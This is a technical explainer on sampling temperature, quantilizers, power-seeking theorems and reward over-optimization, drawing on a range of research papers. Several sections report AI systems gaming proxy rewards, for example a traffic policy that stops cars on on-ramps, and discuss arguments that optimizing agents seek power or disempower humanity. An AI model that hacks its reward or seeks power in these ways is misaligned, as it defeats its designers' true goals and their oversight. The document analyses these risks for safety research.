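Whether sharpening helps depends on whether likelier texts are also better ones. Tomihari and Sato show that the average of any true objective g changes with α at the rate

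Cov(g(x), log π0(x)),

with the covariance under the power distribution. This extends the earlier result that expected reward rises with β at a rate equal to its variance. If likelier answers are more often correct, the covariance is positive and sharpening raises accuracy. For a randomly initialized model, whose probabilities have nothing to do with correctness, they found that accuracy stayed at zero.

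Later work has made this sampling more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial texts in parallel, which makes it 7 to 40 times faster than the Metropolis version, and it matches or beats that version in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewrites at the few points where the model is most uncertain, because the power distribution differs from the base mainly at those points.

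Tomihari and Sato instead shift the extra computation to training. They sampled sharpened answers to 500 mathematics problems and trained the same model to imitate them. With ordinary sampling, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. With a per-token temperature of 0.25, it reached 72.2%, about the same as the 71.4% the original model achieved with the slow sampler.

### Does reinforcement learning do more than sharpen?

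These results support the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model produce answers to which it already assigned high probability. In theory, the two targets coincide only in special cases, such as when the reward is an increasing linear function of the text's log-probability. A reward for correct answers can also favor texts to which the base model assigns low probability.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared whole-text sharpening with reinforcement learning on harder problems. On MATH-500, sharpening raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. The baseline already used a per-token temperature of 0.6, which partly explains why the gain from sharpening looks smaller than in Karan and Du's table. On the 2025 AIME problems, sharpening scored 13.8%, greedy decoding 13.3% and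 the trained model 22.9%. On the 2024 problems, sharpening scored 9.6% and greedy decoding 16.7%. Each year has only 30 problems and greedy decoding ran once, so small differences mean little, but the trained model's lead is clear.

Sharpening also made long answers less reliable. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled to 13.1%. The sampler may have caused this as much as the power distribution did, since ten rewrites per block may be too few for texts of up to 8,192 tokens.

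Zhang and colleagues then traced most of the trained model's advantage to a small number of tokens. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Over 120 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Just forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised accuracy to 13.2%. When they kept that opening but used the base model's most likely token at the later positions where the models differed, accuracy was only 14.7%. Lowering the base model's per-token temperature cannot produce these choices, because it favors the base model's preferred token over the trained model's.

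### Why temperature zero can give different answers

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, but the same prompt often produces different text on different runs. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 in ordinary computer arithmetic, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

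Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identified changes in batch size as the main cause of varying outputs at temperature zero. A common explanation is that the many parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but the usual programs for running a language model add numbers in the same order every time they process the same batch of requests. If the batch size changes, the programs may switch to a different order. A server's batch size depends on how many other people are using it, so a user sees unpredictable results even though every calculation is repeatable.

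The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company used programs that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these programs took 42 seconds instead of 26.

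Rounding changes the chosen token only when the top two scores nearly tie. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices from a small Qwen model, computed alone and then in a batch of 32. The likeliest token changed 62 times (0.19%), and in every case the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. At that rate, if the changes were independent, half of all texts would differ within about 365 tokens, and a single changed token can change all the tokens after it.

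The effect can be large enough to distort test results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format with coarse rounding, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or almost three of the 30 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test.

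A quick check for repeatability can be misleading. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on one model's scores for texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens it changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of the steps for some batch sizes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose output changed in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128.

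Yuan and colleagues recommend using 32-bit arithmetic when reporting a single greedy run, and otherwise averaging several runs at a positive temperature. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce the number of near-ties by training a model to widen the gap between its top two scores. The share of texts that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

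## Why is the limit treated as unbounded optimization in arguments about dangerous AI?

In the zero-temperature limit, an agent faces no penalty for departing from its base distribution, so it will take even the most unusual action for the smallest advantage in reward. If the base was safe because it rarely did anything extreme, that protection is gone. This is why the limit represents an unbounded optimizer in many arguments about dangerous AI. The comparison is only partly right, because an agent with no penalty for unusual actions may still be bad at finding them. Its expected harm is also bounded when it has finitely many options, though the bound is often too high to be useful.

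### The argument

Suppose the base distribution imitates human behavior. Most human behavior is harmless, so disastrous options have tiny base probabilities. But the reward covers only part of what the designers care about, so a disastrous option may score highest. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

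At a positive temperature, the base distribution reduces the probability of rare, high-scoring options. As shown earlier, an option that is rarer than another by a factor r but scores higher by δ becomes equally likely at β = ln(r)/δ, so this protection grows only logarithmically with rarity. If a disastrous plan is a trillion times rarer than a normal one and scores 0.01 higher, the two are equally likely at a β of about 2,763. Making the disastrous plan another trillion times rarer only doubles that figure. In the limit, the base rules out only options with base probability zero.

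Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the same concern in *Embedded Agency* without referring to temperature. They argue that typical outputs avoid the worst failures of a proxy reward, but that "optimizing too hard" leads away from typical outputs. One check they suggest for a design is to ask what would happen if the AI actually maximized its function, which amounts to evaluating the design at zero temperature.

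Ortega and colleagues call β the degree of rationality. They model a boundedly rational chooser as rejection sampling and contrast it with a perfectly rational chooser, which evaluates every option and returns the best. On this reading, an infinite β means unlimited resources. They also say that any behavior is optimal for some objective, so optimality alone is not dangerous. The safety argument also depends on a reward that ranks a disastrous option first.

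### Three meanings of "unbounded"

"Unbounded" can mean that an agent faces no penalty for diverging from the base distribution, that its divergence is infinite, or that it can search through any number of options. The zero-temperature limit guarantees only that there is no penalty.

With finitely many options, the divergence rises no higher than log(1/m), where m is the total base probability of the options with the highest reward. If A, B and C have rewards 10, 9 and 5 and base probabilities 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9, the limit is 6.91 nats. The divergence becomes infinite only if the maximizers have base probability zero, as with a smooth peak in a continuous space. Sampling also never selects an option with base probability zero, though a language model gives every option a positive probability.

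Removing the divergence penalty also does not make an agent good at searching. Best-of-n sampling has no such penalty, yet with n = 10 it finds A only 1% of the time. A hill climber at zero temperature can stay on a local peak forever. Conversely, an agent could know the reward of every option exactly and still sample at β = 1, where it would choose A 2.3% of the time.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, has unlimited search. It considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, and no computer could run it. Real agents are smaller than the world they are part of, so they cannot hold a complete model of it. Unlimited search is therefore impossible in practice, but a designer can remove a divergence penalty by deleting one term from the training objective.

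### A ceiling on expected harm

Let h(x) be the harm that option x does, on a scale where harm is never negative, and let H be the average harm under the base. The tilted distribution multiplies each option's base probability by exp(β r(x))/Zβ. The maximizers get the largest multiplier, so

expected harm under πβ ≤ [exp(β r*)/Zβ] × H ≤ H/m.

The bound also follows from rejection sampling, where the factor in brackets is the expected number of draws. The sampler's final choice is one of the options it drew, so it cannot do more harm than all of them combined. Their expected combined harm is H times the expected number of draws.

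In the three-option example, if A is the only harmful option, the bound is exact at every β, and cooling raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 100% in the limit. The probability of harm instead falls to zero if B is the only harmful option.

The limit equals a quantilizer with q = m (see the section on ties). Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers while at MIRI, proved the corresponding bound for them. According to MIRI, choosing at random from the best 10% of the base's actions causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the base, and choosing from the best 1% causes at most 100 times.

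### When the ceiling is too high to help

For a catastrophe that either happens or does not, expected harm is just its probability. If the base causes it with probability p and produces a maximizer with probability m, the limit causes it with probability at most p/m. This bound is informative only if p is less than m. If p is one in a billion and m is one in a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million. If m is instead one in a trillion, the bound is 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. When the only maximizer is a single sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips, 1/m is about 10^301. When the maximum is a smooth peak in a continuous space, m is zero and there is no bound.

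The choice of base therefore matters a great deal. If the base for a coffee-making robot consists of random motor commands, almost none of them produce coffee, so q would have to be extremely small to be useful. If the base instead imitates people who operate the robot by remote control and succeed half the time, q = 0.25 is enough to make coffee reliably, and the expected harm is at most four times what those people would cause.

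Someone also has to establish that the base is safe. To keep the risk below one in a thousand with q = 0.001, the base must cause a catastrophe less than once in a million draws. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million draws without a catastrophe.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) considers using a language model as the base, with a prompt asking how a good person would accomplish a task. The model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good. As q shrinks, it could also write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable human. A commenter on the post warns that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm from an action has no upper bound. Strictly, the guarantee needs only the average harm under the base to be finite, but rare harms can make that average infinite if they are large enough.

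The ceiling can also multiply over a series of decisions. For example, suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps, each with a base probability of 10%. The base distribution completes all ten once in ten billion attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.1 completes them every time if the dangerous step always scores highest. Each decision stays within its ceiling of 10, but together they raise the risk by a factor of 10^10. Greedy decoding has the same problem because it applies the zero-temperature limit to each token separately.

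If the harms of separate steps add up, the total stays within 10 times the base's total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions under a similar assumption, that harms are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The assumption is hardest to defend for the harms people worry about most, such as a gradual accumulation of power.

### Why a quantilizer is safer than an optimizer

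Taylor's later post, *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), derives the quantilizer from a worst-case problem. The designers know only that, on average under the base distribution, the reward overestimates the true value by at most some amount k. The errors may be anywhere, including where they would do the most damage. The agent maximizes the true value it can guarantee.

In the three-option example, let k be 0.01. The whole error could be in A, which has a base probability of 0.001, so A's reward could be too high by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and its true value might be zero. B's reward can be too high by only about 0.1. In general, the guaranteed value is the expected reward minus k times the largest factor by which the agent multiplies any base probability.

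| Strategy | Largest multiplier | Expected reward | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (β = 0) | 1 | 5.40 | 5.39 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 23 | 8.47 | 8.24 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 69 | 9.06 | 8.37 |
| Tilted, β = 5 | 600 | 9.60 | 3.60 |
| Zero-temperature limit | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 9.01 | 8.91 |

Taylor proves that whenever acting is worthwhile at all, some quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Here that quantilizer has q = 0.1 and chooses A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time.

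*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) restates a related result, that a quantilizer with q = 1/t earns the most reward of any strategy whose largest multiplier is at most t. The tilted distribution at β = 1 has a largest multiplier of 23 and earns 8.47, while a quantilizer with the same cap earns 9.02. But the quantilizer's KL divergence is 2.31 nats, compared with 1.60 for the tilted distribution. Tilting earns the most reward when the limit is on KL divergence instead.

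For rare disasters, capping the multiplier is much safer than limiting KL divergence. A KL limit of one nat still allows some strategy to raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 9.5%. A multiplier cap of e, which also keeps the KL divergence to at most one nat, limits that risk to about 2.7 in a million.

Demski and Garrabrant find quantilization appealing but see several problems with it. Nobody knows where a trusted base would come from or how to estimate its average error. The designer would also be tempted to keep adjusting q for better performance, accepting more risk each time, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizing agent also has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

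In its announcement, MIRI is more optimistic about successors, reasoning that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand decisions to a maximizer if doing so is rare under the base distribution. The harm bound supports this for a single decision, because if building a maximizer has probability p under the base distribution, the quantilizer builds one with probability at most p/q. Over a long series of self-modifications, though, the bounds can multiply, as in the ten-step plan.

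The computation needed for quantilizing also grows quickly. Jermyn points out that a simple implementation takes about 1/q draws to gain log(1/q) in selection, so a thousand draws provide about 10 bits of selection and a million provide about 20. Jermyn doubts this would compete with training a larger model. A reply to the post suggests training a second model on the selected outputs, so that the extra sampling would be done only once. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about AI and rationality, describes the quantilizer as a theoretical tool rather than a practical design.

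### Quantilizing as a limit on bits of output

One objection is that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer with a limited output. On this view, a quantilizer earns as much reward as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a few bits.

The optimizer can match the quantilizer by choosing from a list of pseudorandom draws from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q draws is in the top fraction q, so a list a few times longer than 1/q almost certainly contains one. The optimizer only needs to specify that draw's position in the list, which takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a few more.

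If the base distribution gives every strategy with an n-bit description a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some modest constant c, then the best such strategy makes up at least that fraction of the distribution. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) therefore picks only options at least as good as that strategy. This assumption holds if the base distribution generates options by running random computer programs.

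The first half holds up well in the three-option example. With q = 0.001, log₂(1/q) is about 10 bits. An optimizer with 10 bits can choose among 1,024 draws, which include A 64% of the time. Three more bits raise this to 99.97%, so the few extra bits are needed, and three are enough here.

The second half fails if the base imitates people. Suppose a 100-bit program could describe a harmful strategy that a person would follow with a probability of only 10^−100. If that strategy has the highest reward, an optimizer with 100 bits of output can choose it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 2^−100 chooses it with a probability of at most about 10^−70. The equivalence holds again if the bits can only select among draws from the human base, but then the optimizer is also limited to things a person might have done.

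So the objection is sound for a base of random programs, where quantilizing is no safer than restricting the output. For a trusted base of human behavior, the number of bits matters less than the options they select among. The zero-temperature limit corresponds to an optimizer with about log₂(1/m) bits, which is 10 bits in the three-option example and 1,000 bits for 1,000 coins.

### Does an agent have to reach the limit to seek power?

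In most difficult problems, real agents never reach the limit because the search takes too long. Their mistakes may also differ from those made at the limit. A zero-temperature sampler with a wrong reward and a single best option makes the same mistake every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the errors of real models into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not. It argues that AI failures often follow no coherent goal, and that failures dominated by variance would resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong objective. However, how incoherence changes as models become more capable depends on task difficulty, so there is no simple trend away from the limit.

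Turner and Tadepalli (2022) reply in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that agents can tend to seek power at any temperature. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once to a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest reward in only two of them, so an agent that maximizes reward survives in the other four.

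The general theorem covers any rule that chooses among finitely many options using only their expected rewards, including Boltzmann sampling at every positive temperature. It compares two sets of options, A and B, where B contains n copies of A. This means that n different ways of swapping outcomes each turn A into a part of B without changing the full set of options. Among all the ways to reassign any reward function's values to the outcomes, the number that make B more likely than A is at least n times the number that make A more likely than B.

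In Pac-Man, the outcomes available after surviving contain two copies of those available after dying, so the ratio is at least two to one. Turner and Tadepalli count surviving as seeking power because it keeps more outcomes available. They extend the argument to Montezuma's Revenge, where leaving the first room makes far more final screens possible than staying does.

Their Boltzmann sampler has a uniform base, however, and the result can fail with a different one. The table shows in how many of the six arrangements survival is more likely than death. The second base assigns 98% probability to death and 1% to each fruit, much like training data in which agents usually let people switch them off.

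| β | Uniform base | Base that favors death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 |

With the second base, the two-to-one ratio appears only when β exceeds log(98)/5, or about 0.92. So, as in the original safety argument, a base can suppress the tendency at high temperatures but not in the limit, where only the rewards matter.

With a uniform base, a completely random chooser shows the tendency most strongly, in all six arrangements. The theorem also covers agents that minimize their reward. So the count alone cannot measure danger, and it treats every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. It is also not clear how to apply the theorem to infinite environments where agents see only part of the state. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking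 AI, and they list cases where the results would not apply or would not be worrying, such as an AI that shares human interests.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can bring about the outcome it picks. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A warm Boltzmann sampler over outcomes is like the second driver, who picks a destination at random but can get there. DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to its reward could make it do so. They expect Go-Explore, a later system that explores much better, to be far easier to redirect. The reply therefore answers the objection that real agents are not at zero temperature, but not the objection that they cannot search well enough.

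### From seeking power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this kind of theorem does not support the conclusion people draw from it. He separates three increasingly strong claims: that power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

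In the zero-temperature limit, the sampler also maximizes its whole reward, so if the reward penalizes harm to people heavily enough, the sampler avoids that harm however much power it would gain by causing it. Thorstad argues that catastrophe requires more than a small error in the reward. The agent must greatly undervalue human control, or value some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighs everything else.

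Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence tasked with curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can understand what an instruction leaves out, but it is weak evidence about the best-scoring plan that a much stronger search would find, because the model was answering a question, not searching for a plan.

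Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the opposite case. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so it combines zero temperature with unlimited search. They compare it with two kinds of ignorance:

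- An uninformed policy acts without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for instance, falls over and lies there. This is useless but safe.
- An uninformed reward is a random goal that a highly capable agent pursues. The same robot, if superintelligent, might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two levels. Under their conditions, maximizing almost any fixed proxy leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Each yes-or-no comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit of this information. These bits measure what the designer has told the agent, whereas a quantilizer's log₂(1/m) bits measure how selective the agent's choice is.

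Marklund and colleagues also contrast objectives based on outcomes with objectives based directly on actions, such as imitating a person. The tilted distribution's objective contains both, since its reward can depend on outcomes and its divergence penalty measures how unusual the agent's choices are. As β goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes and only the outcome-based reward remains.

Thorstad disagrees with Marklund and colleagues mainly about how much a trained system will know about human values and whether it will act as an exact maximizer. Marklund and colleagues assume a fixed proxy and perfect maximization, which makes their conclusion strong but leaves open how well it applies to real systems. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, but a result about exact maximizers does not by itself identify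 that amount. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises a similar difficulty about an earlier model, whose theorem describes where optimization ends up but not how quickly it gets there.

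## Does a lower temperature make an imperfect reward more harmful?

Lowering the temperature can make an imperfect reward more or less harmful. It helps while the options that gain probability are better than the ones that lose it, and hurts once they are worse. Often the true objective rises and then falls as the temperature drops, so an intermediate temperature is best. But if the imperfect reward still ranks the best option first, the zero-temperature limit selects that option, even if the reward misranks the others.

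Let r be the proxy reward, which the sampler optimizes, and g the true objective, which the designer cares about. Researchers call it reward hacking, or over-optimization, when r keeps rising while g falls.

### The slope is a covariance

As β rises, each option's probability changes at the rate πβ(x) [r(x) − M], where M is the average proxy reward. Multiplying by g(x) and adding up over all options gives the slope of the expected true objective:

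dE[g]/dβ = Σ πβ(x) g(x) [r(x) − M] = Cov(g, r).

If g equals r, the covariance is the variance of the reward, as before. The covariance is positive when options with an above-average proxy reward also tend to have an above-average true value. It is taken under the tilted distribution at that β, so a designer who compares the two rewards on ordinary outputs learns only the slope at β = 0.

In the three-option example, the proxy rewards of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 5. Suppose their true values are 0, 9 and 5, so the proxy is wrong only about A.

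| β | Probability of A | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.40 | 5.39 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 6.82 | 6.74 | 3.77 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 8.47 | 8.24 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 4.2% | 8.96 | 8.53 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 9.17 | 7.48 | −1.26 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 9.60 | 3.60 | −2.16 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 9.996 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The true value rises while B replaces C and falls as A replaces B. It peaks at 8.54 when β is about 1.46, and from β = 4.2 onwards it is lower than under the base distribution. The proxy reward rises throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the decline. Comparing the two rewards on the base distribution would not predict it either, because their correlation there is 0.97.

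Best-of-n sampling follows the same pattern. The true value peaks at 8.59 when n = 37 and falls to 3.31 at n = 1,000.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a similar failure in simulated traffic. A policy trained on a proxy reward learned to stop cars indefinitely on highway on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do. The proxy correlated well with the true reward for human-like driving, but not for behavior that the base policy almost never produced.

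When the proxy ranks a bad output above the best one by only a small margin, the harm starts at a lower temperature. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), three outputs have base probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output ranks first by 0.02. As β rises, expected acceptability increases from 0.74 to a peak of 0.86 at a β of about 29, then falls. The worst output becomes as probable as the best only at a β of about 160.

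The base offers less protection when the error affects a common output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies with the same largest error, 0.9. Tilting towards the first raises true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, but true reward falls back to 0.40 at β = 20. A narrower family of policies, with one adjustable parameter, ends at a true reward of 0.60 under the same proxy because it cannot concentrate on the overrated output. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and the narrower family's true reward then falls to 0.04 while its proxy score is 0.87.

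### When the limit is right

If the proxy ranks every option correctly, lowering the temperature never reduces the true objective, no matter how wrong the proxy's scores are. For two options x and y drawn independently from πβ, the covariance of g and r equals half the average of [g(x) − g(y)] [r(x) − r(y)]. When the rankings match, these two factors never have opposite signs, so the covariance is never negative.

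The limit itself depends only on the true value of the option the proxy ranks first, or on the average true value of the tied options. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 10, 2 and 5. The proxy then greatly overrates B, and the expected true value falls from 4.71 at β = 0 to 2.40 at β = 1.5. It then rises as probability shifts to A, reaching 6.80 at β = 5 and 9.96 at β = 10. Someone who stopped at β = 1.5 would conclude that the proxy was useless, although further cooling would have fixed the problem.

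Gradient training may not get that far. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad output can stall training if its proxy reward is above the policy's starting average but below the maximum. The policy stays near that output for a while, so the true reward rises more slowly, even though the output with the highest proxy reward is correct.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible patterns as optimization gets stronger: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. They state that these are the only possible patterns for any bounded true reward, but adding a fourth option, D, gives a counterexample. D has a proxy reward of 11, a true value of 9 and a base probability of one in a billion, while A, B and C have their earlier true values of 0, 9 and 5. As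 β increases, the expected true value rises to 8.5, falls to 0.18 near β = 9.2 and rises again to 8.98 by β = 20.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct version for best-of-n. As n grows, performance cannot switch between rising and falling more often than the average true reward does when plotted against an output's rank under the proxy. If that plot rises and then falls, performance has at most one peak, so it is safe to stop increasing n at the first decline. This may not be safe if the plot changes direction several times.

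### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The proxy is r = g + e, where g is the true objective and e is the error. If g and e are independent under the base distribution, then exp(βr) factors into exp(βg) exp(βe), and the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of g. Tilting towards the proxy therefore gives g the same distribution as tilting towards g itself at the same β. The slope of the mean of g with respect to β is Var(g), which is never negative, so lowering the temperature never reduces the mean true value.

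The error still increases the divergence, because the sampler also selects for large errors. If g and e are both Gaussian with variance 1, the expected true value is β, but the divergence is β² nats, compared with β²/2 without the error. At a divergence of 8 nats, the expected true value is therefore 2.8 instead of 4.

This argument works only if the partition function is finite, and that depends on the error's tail. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that light and heavy tails can lead to opposite results.

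In the light-tailed case, they state that the expected true value goes to infinity as the divergence penalty goes to zero, provided g has no upper bound. They say in their discussion that g and e must be independent, but the theorem omits this condition, and the printed proof assumes its conclusion. The factorization above gives a direct proof if the tails fall faster than every exponential.

With heavy tails, as an earlier example showed, a policy can earn a huge proxy reward almost without leaving the base. Kwa and colleagues prove this in general by raising the total probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average proxy reward by about c or more, at a divergence of at most about

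(c/t) log(1/P(r > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises, while c can be arbitrarily large. If the true objective has a light tail, such a small divergence barely changes its average. The policy then has a very large proxy reward but is no more useful than the base.

Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A higher temperature does not prevent it, because the penalized objective has no best policy at any positive β when the tail is heavy. The theorem does not imply that training will find these policies, since that depends on the training process.

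They find the same divide when an agent picks at random among outputs that score above a threshold. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and some further conditions on the tails hold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen outputs grows without bound if the error is light-tailed, but falls back to the base average if the error is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, a very high score usually comes from a large error rather than a high true value.

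Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can change the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

Gui and colleagues derive the corresponding limits for best-of-n when true rewards are bounded and the error is independent. The last column shows these limits for a base model that answers correctly half the time, with a true reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

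| Error in the proxy | Average true reward as n grows | Correct answers in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | the highest possible | 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | that of tilting on the true reward at β = 1 | 73% |
| Student-t (heavy tails) | that of the base | 50% |

All three limits match the result of tilting on the true reward at the largest β for which the proxy's partition function is finite. That β is infinite for Gaussian errors, 1 for these Laplace errors and 0 for Student-t errors.

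### When errors depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it even Gaussian errors can be harmful. Suppose the error has mean zero and a variance σ²(v) that depends on the true value v. Averaging exp(βe) over a Gaussian gives exp(β²σ²/2), so tilting multiplies the probability of v by a factor proportional to

exp(βv + β²σ²(v)/2).

The first term dominates at high temperatures, so better options become more likely, but at low temperatures the second term dominates and favors the options with the noisiest scores, whether or not they are good. Suppose half the answers are good, with value 1 and no error, and half are bad, with value 0 and an error variance of 0.1. The share of good answers rises to 99.3% at β = 10, then falls back to 50% at β = 20 and to 0.2% at β = 25.

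The proxy in this example is unbiased at every true value, so unbiasedness is no protection. Kwa and colleagues make the point with a standard Gaussian true value that the proxy reports exactly, except between −1 and 1, where it adds Gaussian noise with variance 4. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from the noisy band. The average true value approaches 1, the top of the band, instead of growing without limit. (They give the limit as 0, but a true value near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, which makes it much more likely.)

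Gui and colleagues simulated errors that were largest for poor options. In four of six settings, true reward eventually fell as n grew, in the worst case below that of a random choice. In one of those four settings, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case with random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that scored unusually high. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas a heavy tail would allow a large gain in reward with little divergence.

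Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Because over-optimization still occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality.

### What experiments have found

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the usual design for such experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained proxy models on its preferences. When they optimized a policy against a proxy, its gold reward first rose like the square root of its divergence from the base, then declined as the divergence grew. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no simple rule for its effect.

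*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. Suppose true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With a divergence of at most K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data cannot distinguish the rest from average. The logarithm arises because the best of N Gaussian draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log N). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization cannot raise this ceiling, so the largest useful K grows only logarithmically with M. If p stays fixed and is not tiny, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles this limit. For Gaussian rewards, K is proportional to β², so β should rise by a factor of only about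 1.4.

The paper tests this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explains 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. For that proxy, log M explains almost as much, at 99.0%, but √(log M) fits better for the larger proxies. The results are similar for best-of-n and tilting.

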